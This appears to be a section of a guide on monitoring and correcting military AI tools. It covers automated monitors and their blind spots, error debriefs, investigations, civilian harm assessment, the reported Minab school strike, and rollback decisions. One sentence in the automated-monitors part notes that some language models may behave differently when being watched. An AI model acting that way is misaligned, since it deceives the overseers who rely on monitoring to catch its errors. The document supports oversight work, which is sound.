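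The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that training caused the difference. Cadets also did better than the public in the practice rounds, although the gap remained when the researchers allowed for this. A 12-minute survey also doesn't show how an officer would behave after six months with a tool that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate.

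The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had "undergone extensive testing". A unit that labels a tool "fully tested" may therefore encourage its analysts to rely on results from last summer's farmland. It would be better to show them the latest audit results for the area they are working on.

The West Point study measured whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they missed something because the system gave no warning. With the vehicle-marking tool, an analyst would make this second kind of error by overlooking a vehicle that has no box around it. A unit could measure how often this happens by planting images that contain an unmarked vehicle and counting how many of those vehicles the analysts find.

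### Automated monitors

If people are poor monitors, it makes sense to give some of the work to software. A program can check every image instead of 100 a day, doesn't get bored, and can raise an alarm within seconds. The pace of targeting decisions strengthens the case. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 an hour with Maven, according to Kane and Chaudhry. One person reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each.

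Solozobov tested automated monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, after adding several kinds of drift to the data. The monitors detected every case in which the transactions themselves changed. They failed when the transactions looked the same but their link to fraud had changed. No monitor that checks only inputs can detect that kind of drift, because the inputs contain no sign of it.

Fraudsters avoid detection by making stolen payments look normal, and an enemy can do much the same with decoys. An input monitor would probably notice the first snow of winter, but it could easily miss convincing wooden tanks because the images would resemble the tool's training data. The monitor would therefore be least useful against an opponent who had studied the tool.

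Other software estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, designed for tables of data rather than images, that adjusts these estimates when the mix of inputs changes. In slides on the method, Kivimäki (2025) warned that it may not work if the link between inputs and correct answers changes, or if new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. Decoys could change that link, and snow could produce inputs outside that range. Solozobov adds that an older method of this type tends to overestimate performance as the link changes, which can hide a decline in the model's accuracy.

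A unit could also run a second model and look for cases where the two disagree. This requires few resources, but two models with similar training data will often make the same mistakes. Rao and colleagues note that some language models may behave differently when they are being monitored, though this is not a realistic concern for a tool that only draws boxes around vehicles.

Too many false alarms can make any monitor worthless. In an opinion article for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The machine stopped so often, with messages so poorly explained, that operators got used to restarting it, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

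Automated monitors are most useful for deciding where people should look. If the software flags unusual images from one valley, the AI officer can move half of the next day's audits there. The other half should stay random, because otherwise nobody will check the places the monitor hasn't flagged.

The monitor needs testing too, because it may stop raising alarms if its data feed fails. Once a week, the AI officer can give it a few winter images and confirm that the alarm reaches the person on shift.

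## Reporting errors and holding debriefs

After an alarm or an operator's suspicion leads to the discovery of a mistake, the unit has to preserve the evidence, report the error, hold a first debrief, find the causes, assign corrections, and check that people have made them. The first three steps should happen within the first few hours, because evidence disappears quickly and other units may be using the same model version. The rest can take days or weeks.

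In a hypothetical case, the vehicle-marking tool labels a bus as a troop carrier at 09:40. The analyst who is supposed to catch such errors accepts the label, and the bus goes onto a list of possible targets. At 10:05 another officer sees passengers getting off in a sharper image and removes the bus from the list before anyone is hurt.

### Preserving the evidence

Before anybody restarts, updates or rolls back the tool, the unit AI officer should save:

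- the model version, including its settings, prompts and data connections
- the inputs, such as the original video and any map or database record the tool used
- the output exactly as the analyst saw it
- what each person clicked, typed or opened
- the time of each event, and any difference between the clocks on the drone and the workstation.

The display can differ from the log. If the log has a confidence score of 0.55 but the screen showed only a solid red box, an investigator who reads only the log will wonder why the analyst ignored such obvious uncertainty. Someone who hears about the bus may also correct the map at once, which is sensible but destroys evidence unless the officer has already copied the old entry.

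A language model's error can be hard to reproduce because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the supplier hosts the model, it may also replace the version that made the error. The officer should keep the original prompt and answer and ask the supplier to keep that version available.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, go further and propose a continuous archive of what a system did, the sequence of decisions, and what its operators entered. Their essay is an opinion piece, but there is a practical reason to agree with them, since nobody knows in advance which 25 minutes will matter. A unit that can't store everything permanently could keep full records for a month and hold them longer whenever someone reports an error.

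### The first report and the first debrief

If anyone could still act on the wrong mark, the operator should report it at once. The first report need only state what the tool showed, what was really there, how the operator knows, and who may have received the mark. An explanation of the cause can come later. The programme office should then warn every other unit with that version of the tool.

The first debrief should take place within hours, before people forget details or settle on a shared story. It is modeled on the after-action review, which the US Army developed for training in the 1970s. Participants discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, why, and what they will do differently. For an AI error, they should also discuss what the tool showed, what each person would have done without it, and what evidence each check relied on.

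Each person should describe what they saw at the time before anyone reveals the right answer. Someone who knows the vehicle was a bus will find it hard to remember how much it looked like a troop carrier. The most junior person should speak first, since junior staff may otherwise just agree with the commander.

Half an hour is often enough for the first debrief. The group should leave with temporary precautions, such as a second check on every long vehicle, and a list of questions for investigators. It shouldn't settle on a cause yet, because in the first hours people tend to blame the analyst who clicked "accept".

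After a death or a possible crime, the debrief should cover only what the unit needs to know to prevent a repeat that day. Trained investigators should handle questions about individual conduct.

### Finding the causes

| Cause | How it might explain the bus | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An old map shows a barracks where there is now a bus station | Rerun the image with a current map |
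| Model | The tool confuses long vehicles with troop carriers | Run the saved version on other images of buses |
| Interface | The screen hides low confidence scores | Look at the saved display |
| User | The analyst accepted the mark without opening the image | Show the same screen to other analysts |
| Procedure | No rule required a second source | Compare the written steps with what people did |
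| Command pressure | The commander wanted 50 targets by noon | Compare the time available with the time a proper check takes |

Most errors have several of these causes. For each cause, investigators should consider whether the bus would still have reached the list without it.

To test for user error, investigators can mix the image of the bus with ordinary images and give them to several qualified analysts, who get the same screen and time limit as the first analyst. If most of them also accept the mark, replacing the first analyst will change very little.

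A review can easily leave out command pressure, because the commander who set the timetable often appoints the reviewer. The times in the log can help reveal it. If one analyst handled 200 marks in an hour, each got 18 seconds on average. If a proper check takes a minute, the analyst couldn't have checked most of them properly, however careful they were. When the timetable is in question, the reviewer should report to someone above the commander who set it.

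### Making and checking corrections

Each correction needs an owner, a deadline and a test. "Remind analysts to be careful" has no test and will probably lose its effect when the next group of analysts arrives. The owner can test a software change that prevents any bus-sized mark from being sent on without a second image. But each new check takes time away from other checks, so the owner should also measure how long the new one takes.

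Someone other than the owner should confirm that the correction works. For a rare error, a month without a recurrence is weak evidence of that. If a mark like this one gets through every two months on average, there is a 61% chance that none will get through in a given month even without a fix. The AI officer should instead add the saved image to the planted test cases and see whether the new check stops it.

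### Near misses and the Pentagon's incident repository

The bus was a near miss. If people catch 99 of every 100 wrong marks before a strike, a unit that reviews only its strikes learns nothing from the other 99. But the tool makes about 50 wrong marks on a normal day, and no unit can hold 50 debriefs a day. The unit could debrief only the errors that got past at least one check or that only luck stopped, and count the rest in its audits.

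Operators report near misses when they expect that reporting won't hurt them. In American civil aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A commander could make a similar promise. The commander should also not treat a rise in reports as a decline in performance, since people may have started to trust the scheme, and audits are a better guide to the error rate.

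Under the Pentagon's toolkit, teams should report near misses to a shared Responsible AI Incident Repository. CDAO warns that doing so does not automatically satisfy other reporting obligations, and staff need a Defense Department network to look up where else to report. The officer who dealt with the bus might therefore also have to file a safety report and a security report. A tired officer could easily file one report and assume the job was done, so the unit should keep a single checklist of every report it owes.

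It is unclear whether the repository is still running in late 2026, how many reports it holds, or whether anyone warns other units about them. A unit should therefore send its own warnings to other units that use the tool.

### Safety investigations and disciplinary ones

An analyst's admission, "I stopped opening the images at about ten o'clock," may be the most useful fact in a review, but it could also end the analyst's career. Military aviation deals with this conflict by running separate investigations.

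After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally convenes a safety board, whose only purpose is to prevent another crash. The board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use their protected statements to punish them. A separate accident board gathers evidence for possible claims, discipline and a public report.

The two boards have different members. Both receive the factual evidence, such as wreckage, flight recordings and maintenance records, but the safety board does not share the confidential statements or its own deliberations. The accident board has to interview the witnesses again, and the witnesses know that their answers may be used against them.

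Suppliers have tested this protection in court. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), companies sued over a pilot's injuries wanted the confidential statements that Air Force safety investigators had collected. The Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not entitle the companies to them. A supplier whose AI tool contributed to a death would have the same reason to want its users' statements.

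Confidentiality protects what a witness told the safety board, not what the witness did, so legal investigators can still prove the same fact from other evidence. AI tools may provide a lot of that evidence, because the software can record every click. This reduces the risk that confidentiality could help people escape punishment when civilians have died, but it also means that a promise of confidentiality gives the analyst less protection. Commanders should tell operators plainly which records legal investigators can see, or operators will stop trusting the scheme after the first disciplinary case.

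A safety investigation is usually enough for an error that harmed nobody. A death or serious injury calls for both kinds of investigation. If safety investigators find signs of a deliberate breach, such as an analyst who faked second checks, they should stop and hand the matter over before promising anyone confidentiality. An officer whose own orders are in question shouldn't choose which kind to hold.

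Aviation rules don't fit AI errors perfectly. A crash is obviously an accident, but a missile that destroys the building someone selected has worked as designed, even if it was the wrong building. A unit's orders should therefore define a strike on the wrong target, or one based on wrong information, as a reportable error.

An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. An official said in AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* that the Army's investigation aimed to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigation recommended no discipline.

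The nearly 400-page report concludes that the Army made "every effort" to prevent casualties, although some soldiers' sworn statements in it conflict with this. It also includes little about what the Army should improve, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army blacked out large parts, which may contain more. The families have so far received neither a finding on fault nor a useful list of lessons, and one wounded officer has asked Congress for an outside investigation.

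### Civilian harm assessments

A civilian harm assessment establishes whether an operation killed or injured civilians, and how many. It can reveal errors that the unit would not discover itself. If the unit had struck the bus, its records might still show a destroyed troop carrier until a relative or an aid group reported the deaths.

The Pentagon began building a larger system for this work with its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in 2022 and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the following year. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) found that officials had begun shutting down parts of the plan without a formal decision. Meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved, and some funding had ended. As a result, the department "may not comply" with its own policy on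 civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

A commentary in Just Security concludes more bluntly that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the department was still committed to reducing civilian harm. That claim of commitment is hard to reconcile with the department's May 2025 request that Congress repeal the law requiring the center.

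The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unpublished Pentagon document cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials told Turse that the center still had nine staff in July 2026 and that they were not allowed to investigate major incidents. The department also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. On the day of the inspector general's findings, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026).

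Without the database, investigators will find it harder to notice that several wrong strikes came from the same set of old records or the same model version. Staff now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess where civilians are, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. This may save time, but if the assessment relies on the same records as the target list, it will repeat the errors in those records.

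There are some signs of a reversal. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, cut its civilian harm team from 10 people to one and later refilled a few posts, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the political reaction might lead to a partial restoration. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October, but it is unclear whether any wider restoration has taken place.

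### Evidence that debriefs work

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results of 46 samples with 2,136 participants. On average, people and teams that held debriefs performed 0.67 standard deviations better than those that did not. If performance follows a bell curve, the average debriefed participant did better than about 75% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of about 25%, which doesn't mean 25% fewer errors. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulated and real settings.

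This is good evidence for debriefing people, but the study predates today's military AI. An analyst who talks through a mistake may do better the next day, while the model will keep making the same mistake until someone changes it. The benefit of a debrief about an AI tool therefore depends more on the corrections that follow.

*After-Action Review for AI* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) adapted the Army's method. Participants watched an AI system play a strategy game and answered a fixed series of questions about what they expected it to do, what it did, and why. They said the process helped them organise their thoughts, and they considered the system from a wider range of perspectives. These findings come from two small studies based mainly on participants' comments.

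*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment that compared people who followed the process with people who did not. All of them knew the type of game. Those who followed the process found more of the system's faults, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find a given fault.

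These results support using a fixed list of questions in debriefs rather than an open discussion. But participants could see what happened in the game, and nobody's career depended on the answers. After a real strike, investigators may not know what was on the ground, and some of the people at the debrief will have a lot to lose.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

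The Pentagon started its investigation in March. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the department still had not released its findings, and there was no sign of a release in early December.

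Outsiders therefore know about the inquiry only through anonymous sources. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest account, based on officials involved in the investigation. CNN has published separate reporting. The sources may have reasons to blame particular people or software, and outsiders can't check their claims against the full report.

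According to the Los Angeles Times, the UN mission found in its published conclusions that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The mission is a fact-finding body, and no court has ruled on its findings.

The table sorts the reported failures by cause.

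| Cause | What reportedly went wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Anonymous officials; commercial satellite images confirm that the site had changed |
| Model | Maven recommended the site, but there is no public evidence that a model misread an image | Anonymous officials; the supplier denies that its software was at fault |
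| Interface | Alerts about old records existed, but it is unclear who saw them and on which screens | Anonymous sources |
| User | Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Anonymous officials |
| Procedure | No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials |
| Command pressure | Commanders approved targets despite the alerts | Anonymous sources |

#### The record and the missed warning

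The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, according to CNN reporting summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes sense for a missile launcher that moves every night. But the record of a fixed building can also become wrong, and no one will notice the error from its location.

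The New Indian Express noted that confidence that the site was military stayed high through every stage of human review. This is less surprising if the reviewers all relied on the same record. Five reviewers who each have an independent 10% chance of missing an error would all miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If they all read the same wrong entry, adding reviewers barely helps. A debrief should therefore record what evidence each reviewer used as well as how many approved the target.

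#### The timetable

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the opening strikes on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The officials also linked the error to the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets.

If an analyst needed 10 minutes to compare a target's record with a recent image, this additional check would have taken about 167 hours for the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Some sites would have taken longer, and recent images may not have been available for all of them. But the check seems feasible for a large command, even on a compressed timetable.

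The cuts removed another chance to notice the school. Reviews by civilian harm specialists had become routine in recent years, though they were not required. Nobody from Central Command's reduced team reviewed the site, partly because leaders chose not to involve the team in planning. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error.

#### What Maven should have checked

Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

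Palantir's position is plausible under the contract, since a supplier that never agreed to check the age of records has not broken a promise by not checking. But the company has staff inside Central Command's headquarters who keep the software running. If those staff knew that users were relying on a check that did not exist, they should have warned the users, whatever the contract required. There is no public evidence on whether they knew.

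Other sources told CNN that the database already had alerts for badly out-of-date intelligence on possible targets, but that senior commanders bypassed them for the sake of "expediency" (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Both accounts could be true, because the commanders may have seen alerts that staff further down the process did not.

The remedy depends on which failure was more important. If staff wrongly believed that Maven was checking, the answer is better software and a clear on-screen list of what the system does not check. If commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, new software will only give them more warnings to ignore. The remedy would then be to remove any target with an old record from the target list until someone has re-examined it, and to require a named officer to sign for each exception.

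#### What happened after the strike

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this delay unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members, allowing only a handful of officers to see them.

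A US official gave Cohen another explanation, saying that the strike needed an investigation by someone independent of every agency involved and that this was meant to replace the third stage. The official said the investigator's findings reached Central Command in April, but the failures went back years and needed further examination.

This is a reasonable argument for an independent inquiry, but a weak one for keeping the interviews from commanders who were still choosing targets. An aviation safety board restricts the use of testimony against witnesses so that it can spread the lessons quickly, whereas Central Command apparently restricted the lessons. It could have sent every targeting team a one-page warning about old records of fixed sites without revealing who had said what.

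Central Command also ordered the investigation, received the results and has held them since. The officer who led it came from outside the command, but that independence matters less if the command that carried out the strike controls the report. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, though the Pentagon could delay the handover by keeping the investigation open. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

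The only publicly known correction is to the software. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions show that such checks were technically possible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide them before the strike.

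The anomalies that the new functions catch don't show how many they miss. To estimate that, testers could plant 100 records they know are out of date among current ones and count how many Maven flags. If it flagged all 100, its miss rate on records of that kind would probably be below about 3%. The testers should include records like the one for Minab, where the evidence of a change is in a separate system. They should also check whether a commander can still approve the target after the warning appears.

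## Deciding whether to continue, restrict, roll back or return to human-run methods

A commander who learns that a tool has become unreliable usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. Suppose an audit at noon finds that 10 of the vehicle-marking tool's last 100 marks were wrong. The fault could come from last week's update, the snow, or a dirty lens, and the afternoon's drones are already in the air. The commander needs to act quickly to limit the harm, and later decide more carefully what the unit will use until someone repairs the fault.

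The US Air Force already requires yearly training on "deliberate versus real-time" risk management and on who has the authority to make risk decisions, according to a January 2026 instruction quoted in The Mobility Forum's *Risk Management Annual Refresher Training*.

### The immediate choice

The table gives three immediate actions for the vehicle-marking tool. The time limits are suggestions, and a faster or more dangerous system would need shorter ones.

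| Action | What justifies it | Longest time without review |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with extra checks | Errors have risen but are within the limit, and people can catch them before anyone acts | 24 hours |
| Restrict use by place or target type | The errors are concentrated there, and the tool is within its limit everywhere else | Three days |
| Suspend the tool | It is over its limit everywhere, its errors could kill someone before anyone catches them, or nobody knows how often it is wrong | One hour, then daily |

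Continuing with extra checks is the easiest option to order, but it is also the easiest to carry out badly. If a proper check takes a minute, checking 1,000 marks takes nearly 17 hours, or a full shift for two more analysts. A unit without those analysts would in effect be continuing without proper checks. The checks will also miss some errors. If analysts catch four out of five, 20 of the day's 100 wrong marks will still get through.

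People have to be able to follow a restriction without judging each mark. "Don't use the tool inside the town" works, especially if the software blocks marks from that area. An instruction like "be careful with doubtful marks" is too vague to rule out any marks. Restricting by place is usually safer than restricting by target type, because restricting by type relies on the tool's own labels. If the unit stops using the tool's troop carrier labels but the tool labels a bus as a tank, the bus can still reach the target list.

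A suspension needs the quickest review because other people may be relying on the tool. A convoy commander who expects warnings about vehicles on a road should hear within the hour that nobody is producing them.

If a time limit passes without a decision, the unit should move to the next stricter action. Otherwise a temporary arrangement can last for months because nobody has decided to end it. Air defence is an exception, since an automatic shutdown could leave people unprotected. A British unit has less freedom than the table suggests, because JSP 936 requires it to withdraw a system that is outside acceptable bounds.

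Someone more senior should approve any extension. One U.S. Army garrison has a similar rule for its ordinary work. A civilian director can accept low and medium risks, the garrison commander can accept high ones, and only a general can accept extremely high ones. A unit could apply the same idea to how long a restriction lasts. Its own commander could extend the restriction once, but higher headquarters would have to approve a second extension.

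### Where the fault came from

For the considered decision, the most useful thing to know is whether the earlier model has the same fault.

| The fault arrived with | Does the earlier version probably share it? | What this points to |
|---|---|---|
| An update | No | Rollback |
| New terrain, weather or season | Yes, if its training data were similar | Restriction or human reversion |
| Enemy deception | Yes | Human reversion, with a second sensor |
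| Bad source data | Yes | Restriction or human reversion, using another source, while someone repairs the data |

This test gives a team something specific to write in answer to CDAO's question about which situations call for a "downversion".

Returning to human-run methods does not necessarily solve the last two problems, because people can fall for the same decoy or outdated record. The reviewers apparently missed an outdated record before the Minab strike. The unit therefore has to change the evidence it relies on as well as who examines it.

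The timing of a fault is a good first clue to its cause, but it can mislead. A unit may install an update in the same week that it moves into a town, so either could be responsible. Errors may also go unnoticed for three weeks after an update because nobody was checking the affected type of vehicle.

The data can look the same whether the world has changed or the data feed has broken. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. If its records show customers listening less, they may be losing interest, or a failed link between two tables may have filled their activity records with zeros. In the first case the company may need to retrain its model, and in the second it needs to repair the link.

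Leest and colleagues also measured what happens when engineers assume the wrong cause. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that assumes customers have changed was off by 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when the link had failed. Assuming that performance had not changed was off by 0.09 when the link had failed. A wrong diagnosis can therefore be worse than none, which is a good reason to treat the first explanation as a guess.

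Automatic checks can rule out some data faults within minutes because they need no ground truth. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses checks for frozen values, an unusual number of missing values, and averages far outside their normal range. For drone video, the unit could check for a repeated frame, missing location data or a sudden change in brightness. Nobody should retrain the model on data from a broken feed until someone has repaired the feed, or the new version will learn the fault.

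### Running both versions on the same cases

The quickest way to find out whether the earlier version shares the fault is to run both versions on recent images that people have already verified. The unit can do this while the tool is suspended, because nobody acts on the results. Running the test takes minutes, but verifying the images can take days, so the unit should always keep a few hundred recent verified images ready.

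The table shows two invented results, each from 200 cases.

| Result | Fault from an update | Fault from new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 170 | 144 |
| Only version 3 wrong | 20 | 6 |
| Only version 2 wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Both versions wrong | 6 | 44 |

To find out which version is better, the unit AI officer needs only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong. The rest favour neither. Sadeghian and colleagues use a standard test for this:

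z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Here a is the number of cases that only version 3 got wrong, and b is the number that only version 2 got wrong. For the update fault, z is 16 / √24, or about 3.3. If the two versions were equally good, a result this favourable to version 2 would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons. For the new terrain, z is zero, so there is no evidence that a rollback would help.

The bottom row shows whether either version is good enough. In the new terrain, both versions are wrong on the same 44 cases, or 22% of the total. This suggests a shared cause, such as the terrain or the data, so the commander should consider restricting the system's use or returning to human-run methods.

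The officer should also run version 3 on older images that it handled well at acceptance. If it now fails on them, something in the version has changed, even if nobody recorded an update. For example, a supplier may have altered a setting. If both versions do well on all the saved images but the live marks are still bad, the fault is probably in the feed between the drone and the tool.

The choice of cases can bias the comparison. Suppose the officer uses only images that version 3 marked wrongly, since those are the ones people have been investigating. Version 2 will look better even if it is equally bad, because it can't do worse than version 3 on these images and its own false marks are in others. Footage that a parallel human team has already examined is a better source, because nobody selected it for version 3's mistakes. The officer should still count false identifications and misses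 separately.

Two hundred cases are too few to distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 9%, but they will usually distinguish 7% from 20%. That is often enough for this decision. Sadeghian and colleagues adopt a retrained model when z reaches just 1, which would happen by chance about one time in six if the versions were equally good, and otherwise keep the old model. A commander could accept similarly weak evidence for a rollback that the unit can reverse the next day, but not for sending unchecked marks to a target list.

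Plans are harder to verify than vehicle labels, as Pfaff pointed out. Two experienced officers could compare plans from both versions of a planning tool without knowing which version produced each one. They may disagree, but they would at least notice if one version's plans had started routing trucks over a destroyed bridge.

The version that performs best in the comparison may still have other weaknesses. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires that, before a team reuses an existing model, the risk owner has enough information to understand the risk, including the model's assumptions, known errors and operating domain. If version 3 replaced version 2 because the older model confused ambulances with trucks, the commander needs to know that before restoring it.

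### Harm, time, people and the danger of having no system

The number of errors matters less than whether someone can undo them. If a bad delivery plan sends a truck to the wrong depot, a supply officer can correct the mistake, but nobody can undo a strike on a bus. The commander should find the last point at which people can still reverse a mistake. Continuing may be reasonable even with a high error rate if there is a reliable check just before that point, but without one, a much lower rate could justify a suspension.

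Slowing the mission down can make a slower method good enough. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes "tactical patience", an idea from the researcher Larry Lewis. An uncrewed vehicle that may have detected a threat can move closer for a better look instead of firing at once, because losing the vehicle would kill no one. This doesn't work when the possible threat is closing in on soldiers or civilians who can't move. The unit's commander may not control the mission's pace, so a request to slow down should go to whoever does.

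A headquarters may no longer have enough people for human-run methods. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people using Maven did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in 2003. The comparison is rough because other technology had also changed. But if a headquarters with 20 such people returned to human-run methods, it would have to attack far fewer targets, and the commander should explain this to superiors.

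JSP 936 requires teams to consider carefully whether an AI system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" when it meets conditions outside its operating domain. A system that fails safe stops doing anything dangerous, while one that fails operational keeps working in a reduced form. The vehicle-marking tool can usually just stop, but a missile defence system needs a way to keep working, because people are often too slow to take over and having no system may be the worst option.

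The danger of having no system depends on the actual threat, which people can misjudge. American Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 relied so much on automation because they expected heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. That is about one for every 20,000 coalition flights, a rate that would look excellent in a test report but was far too high when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

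The Army later restricted automation by target type, and a person now decides whether to fire at aircraft. This suggests that a commander who is told a system is too important to switch off should ask how many real threats appeared in the past week, how many of them the backup would have missed, and how many friendly or civilian objects the system examined in that time. The answers may justify keeping the system for only one kind of target.

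### Working through the example

Suppose the unit's audits now show that version 3 is wrong 10% of the time, which is its limit. The unit has 1,000 cases a day, each a possible military vehicle. As before, all figures are invented.

| Option | Correct marks a day | Wrong marks a day | Cases left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 at 10% | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Version 2, if its old 7% still holds | 930 | 70 | 0 |
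| Human team | 192 | 8 | 800 |

If version 2's old result holds, it is better than version 3 on both counts, and the commander should roll back. Compared with the human team, version 2 produces 738 more correct marks a day and 62 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra correct marks for each extra wrong one. On these figures, the human team is the better choice only if a wrong mark does more than about 12 times as much harm as leaving a vehicle unfound.

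As with the limits, the answer depends on how the unit uses the marks. Version 2 is the better choice if an analyst verifies each mark before anyone acts on it. If the marks go almost directly to a target list, the human team is better, even though it leaves 800 cases undone. The unit should use the ratio only to rank options that are already within its limits for each type of error.

#### If version 2 fails in the new terrain

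Version 2's 7% error rate was measured on summer farmland, and the unit has since moved to an area that includes a town. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 marks are in the town, and version 3 gets a quarter of those wrong but still only 5% of the rest. That makes about 62 wrong marks in the town and 38 outside it, or 100 in total.

The unit AI officer runs both versions on 200 verified cases from the town and gets the "new terrain" result above. If version 2 also gets a quarter of its marks wrong in the town, and 7% wrong elsewhere, it would make 115 wrong marks a day. Rolling back would therefore add 15 wrong marks a day, although the original test results seemed to favour it.

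A restriction works much better. Version 3 continues outside the town, where it makes 750 marks, and the human team takes over inside, where it can handle 200 of the 250 cases. Together they make about 904 correct marks and 46 wrong ones, and leave 50 cases undone. This gives slightly more correct marks than version 3 alone and less than half the errors, because the unit uses its few people only where the tool is worst.

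The arrangement assumes that the human team's 4% error rate will hold in the town, where buses, vans and narrow streets may make the work harder. It also assumes that the team is available. If its members are the same analysts who check version 3's marks, moving them into the town weakens the checks everywhere else. The unit should measure the team's error rate and availability during the first few days.

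#### If the tempo can be cut

Suppose higher headquarters agrees that the unit needs to watch only one supply road for the next week, and that road produces 200 cases a day. The human team can do all of them with 8 wrong marks. Version 3 would make 20 at its current rate, and version 2 would make 14 even if its old error rate still held. The unit therefore has no reason to use either model until the number of cases rises again.

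A smaller cut in the daily caseload also helps. At 500 cases a day, the human team could take the 200 where a mistake would be most dangerous and leave the other 300 to version 3. With a 10% error rate, version 3 would make 30 wrong marks and the team 8, for a total of 38, compared with 50 if version 3 did everything.

### How commanders go wrong

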